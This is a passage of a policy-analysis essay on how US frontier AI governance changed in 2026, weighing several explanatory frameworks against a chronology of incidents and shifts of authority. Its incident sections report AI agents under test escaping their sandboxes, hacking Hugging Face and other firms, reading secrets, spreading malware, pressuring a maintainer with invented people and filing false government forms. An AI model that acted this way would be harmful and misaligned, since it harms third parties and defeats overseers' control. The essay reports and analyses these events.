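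The Congressional Research Service compares the order's treatment of AI to the controls on sensors, lasers and avionics under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement that limits exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Under such controls, officials try to keep a capability away from adversaries while their own side uses it, so they can favour both very fast development and very tight control. They also have little need for the public duties, equal treatment of similar companies and published reports that risk governance depends on.

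This account explains several otherwise puzzling facts, such as why the June directive named foreign nationals and why officials kept an unclassified framework private. It also fits Trump's choice of Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his new AI czar.

But a government that cared mainly about security would probably have included biological weapons in its tests, and Order 14409 covers only hacking. Such a government would also be strict about computer chips. The page for *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), a podcast episode about the directive, includes a complaint that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes let the chips used to make them go to China. Curi reports that the Commerce Department, not the National Security Agency, manages the model reviews. National security control therefore describes June and July 2026 well but September rather badly, since the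 accord relies on auditors and company boards.

### There is no regime, only improvisation

In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, Bailey (2026) calls the events of June "vibe policymaking", meaning that officials reacted deal by deal, with no clear standard, public explanation or predictable process. Bailey, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks the government lacks a reliable way to measure the risk from frontier models, an agreed procedure for acting on it, and an institution built for either job.

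Bailey's main evidence is how the directive began and ended. Weeks later, the government had not published its reasons for issuing the directive or for ending it. Anonymous officials attributed the directive to a finding by Amazon. Like Anthropic, Bailey objects that weaker models had the same flaw, and he says those models had been publicly available since October 2025. If he is right, officials could not tell a new danger from an old flaw in a stronger model.

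Bailey wants agencies to have regular access to models before release. He also wants a scale for scoring risks, like the one security experts use for software flaws. Anthropic has proposed such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Each score would trigger an action that officials had chosen in advance. Bailey wants the law or a published procedure to state who decides, on what evidence, with what notice, and how a company can appeal.

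Bullock's objection is mainly legal. The directive rested on powers not designed for AI, and Anthropic got no due process. He calls the result a de facto licensing regime. Without legislation, he expects security agencies to keep handling these risks case by case. He also worries about capacity, because serious federal intervention may become necessary within ten years, possibly within two, and an agency cannot build the expertise for it in a few months. He notes that Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. Lutnick's department nevertheless issued the toughest federal measure of the year, which is hard to explain as considered policy.

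Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the charge from the opposite direction. His Washington Examiner commentary of 29 May, *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), calls the turn away from light-touch regulation a "textbook overcorrection". He argues that models were always going to improve, so a government that abandons its approach whenever they do never really had one. He also points to the early internet, when no regulator foresaw online shopping on today's scale and strict rules might have prevented it. That example is less useful for frontier AI, because the worry about Mythos concerned an ability the model already had.

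Companies had a similar complaint. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by late June, some people in the industry who had bet on Trump's laissez-faire approach were longing for Biden-style regulation. They may have found Biden's reporting rule, with its published threshold, easier to live with than a letter that could arrive at any time.

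The record is more orderly than these critics allow, however. The executive order barely changed after Trump refused to sign it in May, according to an editor's note to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). Officials then met their August deadline and put three companies' models through review. Londono himself had become more favourable by October. His *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) calls a voluntary commitment between the White House and leading AI companies in many ways a positive step, though he thinks it leaves questions open.

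Improvisation is also compatible with either of the other readings. The FDA improvised over the elixir in 1937, and a new regime followed within a year. Governments often make policy from whatever is available, as Wilder and Howlett argue, and still have settled goals. To show that there is no regime, critics would have to show that the ranking of goals keeps changing. The best evidence for that is Curi's account of the people involved. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles have encouraged some oversight behind the scenes, while David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael fear that it would slow development or reduce competition. If policy depends on which of them last persuaded the president, it will keep changing.

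### Where the readings part

Much of the dispute is about whether the incidents of 2026 contradicted the innovation-first approach. People who see a real shift think officials discovered in June that voluntary measures and existing law could not deal with a model like Mythos. Londono thinks existing arrangements were working, because developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's centre test their models as an early warning system. Bailey's point about the older models raises the possibility that the finding behind the directive was not new enough to contradict the approach.

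The readings also differ on who now decides. In CNBC's July report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denies that the government approves releases. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) complicates the question further, reporting in November that the administration had asked officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office. If a company refused a government request and suffered no consequences, that would be good evidence that developers still decide. The dispute over cryptography research could become such a case.

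The remaining disagreement is about whether the measures will last. Liu expects a voluntary scheme to become binding only if officials deliberately create a way for that to happen. Kupor has suggested that different agencies might end up regulating different parts of AI, which would be one way. So far the task force has relied on warnings. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that in October it told AI companies to report incidents and that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force should finish early in 2027, soon after the deadline for hiring auditors. If a company has missed that deadline by then, the government's response will show whether it is willing to act on its warning.

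## Did the incidents of 2026 contradict the innovation-first approach?

The Treasury's forecasts of the 1970s counted as failures because its own economists had made them in advance. The incidents of 2026 should be judged the same way. Several were alarming, but they contradict the innovation-first approach only if its supporters had expected something else.

### What its supporters expected

Vice President Vance summarized the innovation-first approach at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Adam Thierer had argued for years that basing policy on hypothetical worst cases prevents the best cases from happening. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration called AI too important to smother in bureaucracy at such an early stage.

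These statements contain three expectations: severe harms are mostly speculative for now, developers and existing law can deal with the harms that do occur, and rules made in advance do more harm than they prevent.

The expectation about severe harms had an exception for national security. The Action Plan warned that the strongest models might soon bring new risks of this kind, including cyberattacks, and recommended testing them for that reason. A model that was very good at hacking would therefore not contradict the approach by itself. Harm that voluntary testing failed to catch, developers who hid what had happened, or victims whom existing law could not help would be stronger evidence against it.

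### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, 2026). It gave the model to a small group of firms, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, so they could look for weaknesses in their own products first (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card, its technical description of a model, without also selling the model. Willison, a software developer, thought the restriction sounded necessary.

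Nobody was hurt, and the company had held back a valuable product although no law required it to. This gives supporters of the innovation-first approach a strong example of a developer restraining itself. But the restraint depended on one company's choice, and OpenAI wrote in August that many other models, including ones that anybody can download, would soon be about as capable.

Mythos does not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event either, since it caused no harm and the developer presented it in its own terms. Yet officials changed policy more after the Mythos announcement than after any break-in later in the year. Within ten weeks, Trump had signed Order 14409 and the Commerce Department had issued its export directive.

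Officials acted against the innovation-first approach when they issued the June directive, although the publicly known facts did not contradict it. If they had trusted developers and existing law, they would have left Anthropic to deal with the flaw. And if Bailey is right that older models shared the flaw, officials had found nothing new.

The episode also supports the expectation that rules have drawbacks. To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic added a safeguard that it admitted would block some harmless requests. Alex Stamos, an executive at the security company Corridor, complained in Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) that the White House's restrictions had made models harder to use for defence.

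### Models under test break into other companies

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent was its own. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off. The models got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

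They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data and called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face's security team stopped the breach.

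OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It reports that one of the company's teams had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it and the tests restarted, but the leaders who handled the repair did not know what the agents had been doing. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within days.

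OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Staff found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, at three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in the worst case Claude took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic had incorrectly told the models that they had no internet access. Meta reported a similar case in the following weeks.

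There is a good argument that the innovation-first approach could handle these incidents. Experts consulted for Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in human-built test environments, which companies can fix. No federal law required OpenAI or Anthropic to publish anything about the incidents, but both did so within days of discovering them. Both also invited METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to investigate. OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made within a month.

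The argument against the innovation-first approach is that dealing with problems afterwards only works if somebody notices them. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations that Claude broke into, and neither had detected anything. A company can sue for negligence, but not over a break-in it doesn't know about. Federal hacking law is not much help, because it mostly punishes intentional break-ins, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had meant to attack these companies.

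The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The government's voluntary review under Order 14409 is designed around a planned release, so it would probably have missed this model even if OpenAI had cooperated fully. Courts and customers would probably have missed it too, because they normally encounter a product only after it is on sale. Of all the events of 2026, the July break-ins come closest to an anomaly for the innovation-first approach, because they happened at a stage where that approach relies almost entirely on the developer's own care. New York's and Illinois's laws, at least, cover internal models.

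People also disagreed about what kind of failure the incidents were, as Wilder and Howlett would expect. In July Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's disposition to act as its developers intend. Its later reassessment found two recurring alignment problems: a tendency to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and what Anthropic called "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task. A reckless model is harder to leave to the developer to fix than a faulty test environment, because customers may go on to use the same model.

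### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in the same month. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and shut the tests down within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm, though it admitted that harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided.

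The institute had given the models internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do. A misconfigured task explained part of the behaviour, but some agents acted the same way when the task was set up correctly. The institute could not yet say when the agents understood they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test.

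This accident was an anomaly for more than one theory of regulation. The tester was a government body with capable staff, and governments of every kind have treated testing as the safe and uncontroversial part of AI policy. A law requiring more state testing would also have created more occasions for such accidents. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed cases on the same day.

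The official response was to fix the tests. The institute restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring, and it mainly advised businesses to get ordinary computer security right.

### Government websites

On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a Claude model in testing had filled in 20 visa applications on the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had not processed any of them. Another Claude model had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. On 9 October Anthropic published a report on these and other cases. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports the company's view that these cases were less severe than the earlier ones.

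The harm was tiny compared with the Hugging Face breach, but the White House reacted much more sharply. On the day of the report, the leaders of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force declared that telling the government about incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints their full statement, which applied to every AI company and included the line that "innovation will never be an excuse for compromising national security". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls it a rare effort by the administration to get more power over these firms.

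Perhaps officials cared more because the websites were the government's own. It may also have mattered that there was now a body whose job was to respond, which had not existed in July.

The department's ordinary checks were enough to handle the visa forms, but the delay in disclosure was harder to excuse. The department learned in October of a form that a model had sent in May, and the task force's warning about "delayed notification" amounts to an admission that voluntary disclosure had been too slow. But the task force did not say what would happen to a company that failed to disclose an incident, and it based the duty to disclose on the September accord, which is not a law.

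### The November outages

The only event of the year that did large, visible harm probably had nothing to do with AI. On the afternoon of 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped takeoffs across the United States. The stop lasted less than five hours, but airlines cancelled nearly 18,000 flights, according to *'Walkie-talkie and paper just doesn’t cut it anymore'* (Lin, 2026). Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency also had outages that week.

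The FAA grounded every US flight three days after extending an AI scheduling tool to the whole country. Within hours, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, put the two events side by side in *What could possibly go wrong?* (2026). The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed overloaded network equipment, and officials denied any connection with the tool. Bot Mutiny's *The FAA Grounded Every US Flight Days After Expanding an AI Tool* (2026), a blog's summary of the early reporting, pointed out that nobody had yet proved the root cause. In *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* (2026), Whittaker, who has reported on security for more than a decade, wrote that big outages are almost never attacks and blamed old systems and years of underinvestment.

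The outages may be indirectly linked to AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that organisations are hurrying to patch flaws that AI has found, and that hurried patches can themselves break things. The director of national intelligence gave this as the reason for the National Security Agency's outage. If that is right, Mythos and models like it have harmed people who never used them, in a way that neither side of the regulatory argument had predicted. The harm is slow and scattered, though, so it is unlikely to focus attention on AI rules.

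On the evidence so far, the outages do not count against the innovation-first approach, although they have the features Birkland looks for. They were sudden and unusual, and everyone heard about them at once.

### Which policy steps followed which incident

If incidents were driving policy, new measures should come soon after them and should not already have been on the way.

| Policy step in 2026 | What had just happened | Already in preparation? |
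|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, May | Mythos, April | Partly: the testing centre had made similar agreements since 2024 |
| Order 14409, 2 June | Mythos | Little sign of it before April |
| Export directive, 12 June | Officials learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards | No |
| Illinois audit law, 6 July | Mythos | Yes: it built on California's law of 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | OpenAI's disclosure, two days earlier | Yes: the sponsors had published a draft in June |
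| Federal testing framework, by 1 August | The July break-ins | Yes: Trump had set the deadline in June |
| Accord, 29 September; task force, early October | Two months of disclosures | Unclear |
| Demand for incident reports, 9 October | Anthropic's report, the same day | No |
| Deadlines for hiring auditors, 3 December | The November outages | Yes: the task force began work in October |

Only the demand of 9 October plainly followed harm by an AI model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted at the time that the July incidents came to light after weeks of debate in Washington about what to do. California, New York and Illinois had finished their frontier laws before OpenAI's disclosure. The summer steps that came closest to compulsion followed evidence of what a model could do, and came before any model was known to have done it.

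This order of events is evidence against the simple crisis view. It also gives little support to Hall's account, because accumulated failures can't explain measures that came before most of the failures. But the table shows only when measures appeared, and incidents can also change their content. In August, for example, Representative Subramanyam asked for new language in the FRONTIER Act on containing models during tests.

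The accord is the hardest step to classify. It followed two months of bad news and added outside auditors, which no one in the administration had promised in the spring, but it was also the kind of voluntary arrangement the innovation-first approach recommends. Trump announced the task force days later, and ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quoted its purpose as making sure "that America continues to lead the World" in AI.

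### What a visible disaster would add

Two of the three conditions behind earlier reforms already exist. Congress has bills that are nearly ready, and the voluntary accord is an arrangement people could blame. The third condition is an organised advocate, a role at least partly filled by the bills' sponsors, the safety groups and even some of the companies.

The incidents of 2026 had few victims the public could picture. The harm consisted of stolen passwords, some rows in a database, a shaken volunteer and twenty useless forms. Developers and testers also wrote most of the first full accounts. They seem to have been fairly candid, but a company that discloses its own accident can choose when to do so and how to describe it. A disaster that killed people or shut down a hospital would take that choice away and make it very hard to call severe harm speculative.

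An incident might not make its cause clear. In 1937 the FDA could trace a death to a bottle of medicine. After an outage, investigators may need weeks to work out which system failed and why, and by then people have usually accepted the first official explanation. Ten days after the flights stopped, The Week's *FAA* (2026) raised the possibility that the cause was routine government failure. If an AI tool had been at fault, its makers would have had those ten days to suggest the same explanation.

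Evidence on how the public would respond is thin. Journalists noticed unease in November. PBS News' *Could everything be broken?* (2026) grouped the grounded jets, the Microsoft outage and "AI chaos" together, and Whittaker writes that the first thing people ask about any big outage is whether it was a cyberattack. This is evidence of suspicion, but not of a demand for rules. General support for rules was high before these incidents. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, but Congress passed no such rules.

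A disaster would probably change what legislators had time for more than what voters wanted, much as in 1938, when few people outside Washington knew a drug bill existed. Legislators would then turn to whatever bill was already drafted. In 1962, after an effective drug caused a disaster, they passed a rule about whether drugs worked. The FRONTIER Act's power to stop a model covers only catastrophic risks, and the next serious accident may well be smaller, or start in a test that nobody outside the company knows about.

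## Whose judgement governments rely on

After each incident of 2026, officials had to decide whose judgement of its seriousness to believe. Hall puts this kind of choice near the start of a paradigm's decline. Callaghan, for example, overruled the Treasury in 1977, two years before a new government put inflation ahead of jobs. If frontier AI policy is following the same course, authority should be moving from defenders of the innovation-first approach to people who would rank its goals differently. A change of advisers alone would not count, since a president can make one without changing his mind about the subject.

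### The government's own testers

The US government's natural source of expert judgement is the Commerce Department's testing centre, which began as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches the change of vocabulary that the White House announced in September in its *Fact Sheet* (2026).

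The US centre's budget probably matters more than its name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, although the United States has most of the leading developers. The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration fired a new director within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his resignation on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Since then the head of the centre's parent institute has also been its acting director.

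At first the White House seemed ready to do without CAISI. Order 14409 gave the deciding role to the National Security Agency and did not mention the centre. The centre had announced its new testing agreements while the White House was still working on the order, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that somebody had instructed the centre to take the announcement down (Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026)). But by October, reviews of new models were going through the Commerce Department. The most likely reason is that few other civilian officials knew how to test a model.

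The administration then planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report in The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices.

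Critics worry that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being near the president could bring the centre attention and money. Nobody has produced an altered finding, and the account of informal reporting rests on two anonymous sources. There is better evidence that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

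This is nearly the reverse of what happened in Britain in 1976, when the release of the Treasury's economic model let outsiders argue with the Treasury on roughly equal terms. Outsiders who doubt the American government's judgement about an AI model now have less information than they had a year ago. On Hall's account, that should make it harder for a rival view to win.

### The president's advisers

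The security agencies gained the most formal authority in 2026 but had little spare capacity to use it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, notes that the National Security Agency escaped the steepest budget cuts but lost its leaders in a political purge in 2025. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks and also had a part in the order, lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials. CISA is hiring again, and about 400 candidates were going through checks in November.

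Influence over AI policy shifted faster inside the White House than among the agencies. Through 2025 David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, both from Silicon Valley, were the main architects of that policy. By June 2026 Sacks had given up day-to-day work and Krishnan was about to leave. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) lists Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, among those who gained influence as the two stepped back. None of the three had a technical background. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was carrying on Sacks's work, including the push to override state laws.

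Bessent's rise is the part of the story most like Hall's. He doesn't oversee AI testing, but banks and operators of critical infrastructure trusted him, and he was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system. Wiles, a political strategist who had seldom dealt with AI, listened to him and helped to reopen contact with Anthropic. Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent. So somebody with different priorities got a hearing because of an event that the old advisers had not prepared for, as one would expect if the old approach was losing authority.

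But Bessent did not have a theory like the one monetarists offered Thatcher, which explained what caused inflation, what to do about it and which advice to ignore. He was worried that hackers might attack banks, and a government can act on that worry while still putting speed first everywhere else. He also had rivals within the government. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent's allies thought Cairncross was not moving urgently enough. Lawfare had already asked whether the national cyber director's office, which Congress created to coordinate cyber policy, was designed to handle risks that involve so many departments.

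Trump responded in October with the Super Intelligence Force. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. Vice President Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The body has no budget or statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Kupor told Curi that it has explicit orders from Trump to let nothing hold up innovation and to keep America ahead while finding a safe way forward.

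Thatcher filled her economic committees with people who shared her new ranking of goals. Trump put people who favour some oversight and people who distrust it on the same body, and gave them a ranking of goals much like the one he had in 2025. The body looks like an attempt to manage a disagreement, and a government that has settled on a new paradigm does not behave that way.

The officials in charge then changed again. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy After Staff Upheavals* describes Wiles as the undisputed coordinator of AI policy for the previous eight months. On 6 November, days after the midterm elections, Trump replaced her with Stephen Miller. Cairncross, one of the two officials the testers were supposed to report to, was out within two weeks, reportedly because Miller thought he lacked the credentials (Matishak 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross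 out as White House resets cyber leadership*).

Clayton took over as acting cyber director while also serving as intelligence director, AI czar and joint head of the task force. According to *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026), an administration official said this would last only until the Senate confirmed a successor, Kirsten Davies of the Pentagon. A former CISA official warned that the turnover would lead the administration, in some ways, to "cede the narrative back to the companies".

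Authority changed hands a good deal in 2026, but often because somebody had resigned or lost the president's confidence. None of the newcomers was known for a different theory of how to regulate AI. An adviser three weeks into the job also depends heavily on people who know the subject, most of whom work for the developers.

### Who was in the room

The framework for reviewing models before release was the most detailed set of rules federal officials wrote for frontier models in 2026. On 4 August the White House met about it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to the arrangement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed it.

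According to press reports that Nolan summarises, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or the security risk. Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, appear to be left out, and some companies that make them were unsure whether they could choose to submit one. The exemption might help these companies catch up by leaving them fewer obstacles, though it might hurt them if customers came to prefer government-approved models.

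The exemption also leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight ones from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A wider consultation would probably have raised this omission but might not have fixed it, because a voluntary American scheme has no power over developers in China.

People with opposite views of the risk complained about the process. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only the companies have read it. Adam Thierer, who defends permissionless innovation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything Biden had done. Representative Trahan wanted a civilian agency that people could question to do the job. Thierer's complaint is the most telling, because he would have had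 little to complain about if innovation-first thinkers had still held authority that summer. But the people who fear the technology most had not replaced them.

The pattern held in the autumn. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing of the September accord but did not sign, and nobody asked a European company to sign. Trump gave the task force a list of groups to deal with, including consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as the developers. Kupor planned to start with the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries. Neither list mentions independent AI researchers. Trump has asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on the risks, but Sacks is a member.

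Other governments have given outsiders a firmer role. The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts who can formally warn the AI Office that a model may be dangerous. Independent academics led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, with comments from about a thousand participants, though campaigners complained that developers got separate meetings. In California, Governor Newsom rejected a strict bill and then asked academics what to do instead. The law he signed a year later followed much of their advice about disclosure. This closely fits Hall's finding about Britain, since experts helped choose the tools after a politician had already ruled out the more demanding goal.

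### What the outside experts disagree about

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is the nearest thing to an official expert consensus. Governments commissioned it after the Bletchley summit. Ninety-six experts worked on the 2025 edition, with an advisory panel nominated by thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. By design, the report summarises evidence and recommends no policies. *Time* magazine reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the second edition after backing the first.

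Experts also agree less than the word "consensus" suggests. The 2025 report found that they differed greatly over whether people could lose control of advanced AI, which some thought implausible and others thought likely. They agreed more about present harms such as fraud and fake images. Ministers could find scientific support in the report either for strict rules on frontier models or for waiting.

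Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists then at Princeton, make the most developed case that people overstate the danger of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions come quickly, so people will have time to adapt. They want governments to make society more resilient, for instance through better computer security, and think that restricting who may build powerful models would concentrate power without stopping misuse. They go beyond calling for light regulation by explaining how harm would happen and proposing ways to address it.

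Their view and Bengio's would lead officials to read the same incident differently. Somebody who thinks of AI as a normal technology would see the break-in at Hugging Face as an ordinary security failure that ordinary defences then caught. For somebody worried about control, the important fact is that the models left a closed test without anybody telling them to. More data about the incident would not settle this disagreement, a problem Kuhn called incommensurability.

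Evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that measures how long and difficult a task AI can finish by itself, test models instead of predicting the future, but without legal powers they see only what companies agree to show them. METR's role in the July incidents depended on invitations from the companies. Ferguson, a senior administration official and one of the task force's leaders, has also opened a Federal Trade Commission investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over the agents that escaped their tests. An investigation isn't a finding of fault, but the administration's accord relies on outside auditors, and METR is one of the best-known candidates for the job.

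### Whose forecasts held up

A government that can't judge an argument can at least check who has been right before. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The public and the superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic.

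Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecast was among the bolder ones, but it was also too low. He predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and they reached 94 per cent by September.

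In the 1970s the Cambridge economists lost credibility when their central predictions failed, which helped the monetarists. By that standard, anybody who opposed rules because they expected slow progress should have lost some authority by now. This applies to only part of the case for waiting. Londono opposes new rules while holding that models were always going to improve, and Thierer's argument is mainly about the costs of regulation.

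The scores also measure the wrong things for a regulator. They cover test results and revenue, and a person can predict both correctly and still be wrong about harm. The models of 2026 were much stronger than most forecasters expected, but the damage traced to them was small, so a forecaster could have been wrong about progress and right about harm. A scorecard for predictions about accidents, or about the effects of particular rules, would be more useful to a legislator, but no comparable one exists.

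The forecasters with the best record were the people who build the models, can see unreleased ones and profit when others believe that AI is advancing fast. Officials have good reason to ask them what is coming, but much less reason to ask them how strictly to regulate it. Yet the same executives answer both questions, often in the same meeting.

### Voters and the midterms

Hall argued that the 1979 election settled what the experts could not. Opinion polls suggest that American voters would support a change in AI regulation. The 2025 Gallup survey found broad support for safety rules even if they slowed development. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 58 per cent of the public and 56 per cent of about a thousand AI experts worried more that government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go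 too far.

The two groups disagreed about nearly everything else. Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public, so the experts' support for regulation did not come from pessimism about AI. Pew asked these questions in 2024, before any of the events that supposedly changed officials' minds. Majorities of both groups already leaned towards regulation, but federal policy went the other way for the next year and a half. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments adopt a new approach when expert or public opinion reaches some level.

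People can tell pollsters they favour AI rules and still vote on prices or immigration. The Associated Press and Axios both describe growing public anxiety about AI in the autumn of 2026, but there is no good evidence that AI decided the midterms.

Republicans lost control of Congress (Whisnant (2026), in *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*), and Trump faces a Democratic Congress from January. On Hall's account, policy change depends on whether the winners rank goals differently and can put that ranking into practice, so it would not matter much if few people had voted because of AI. The Conservatives, for example, won in 1979 mainly because Labour's incomes policy had collapsed, but they brought in monetarism.

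Neither condition clearly holds. Democrats and Republicans each sponsor several of the frontier AI bills, and Democrats disagree with each other about whether to override state laws. The two parties have not adopted rival approaches, whereas the British parties had by 1979. Democrats have also won only the legislature. Thatcher could fill the government with people who agreed with her, but Trump will still choose the officials who run AI policy and can veto any bill.

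Congress does have a say over appointments, and it was already affecting them in November. Cairncross left when he did to give Trump time to get a successor confirmed before January, according to Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The nominee to run CISA, Mike LoSapio of the software company Palantir, was facing opposition from both parties. Democratic committee chairs will also be able to demand documents, most obviously the unpublished review framework and the testing centre's unpublished reports. If the chairs get these documents, outside experts could check the government's judgement for the first time since the centre stopped publishing. That would be a smaller change than a new law, but it is close to what members of parliament did to the Treasury in 1976.

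### Whether industry influence explains more

Someone might reasonably object that this focus on expertise overlooks a more obvious explanation, the industry's influence. AI companies are among the richest in the world, the president listens to them, and policy has mostly stayed where they wanted it. Sacks's concerns apparently stopped the May order, the version Trump signed gave the government less time with each model, and the September accord let the companies choose their own auditors. Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* reports that Trump has also considered having the government buy stakes in AI firms, which would give it a financial interest in fast growth.

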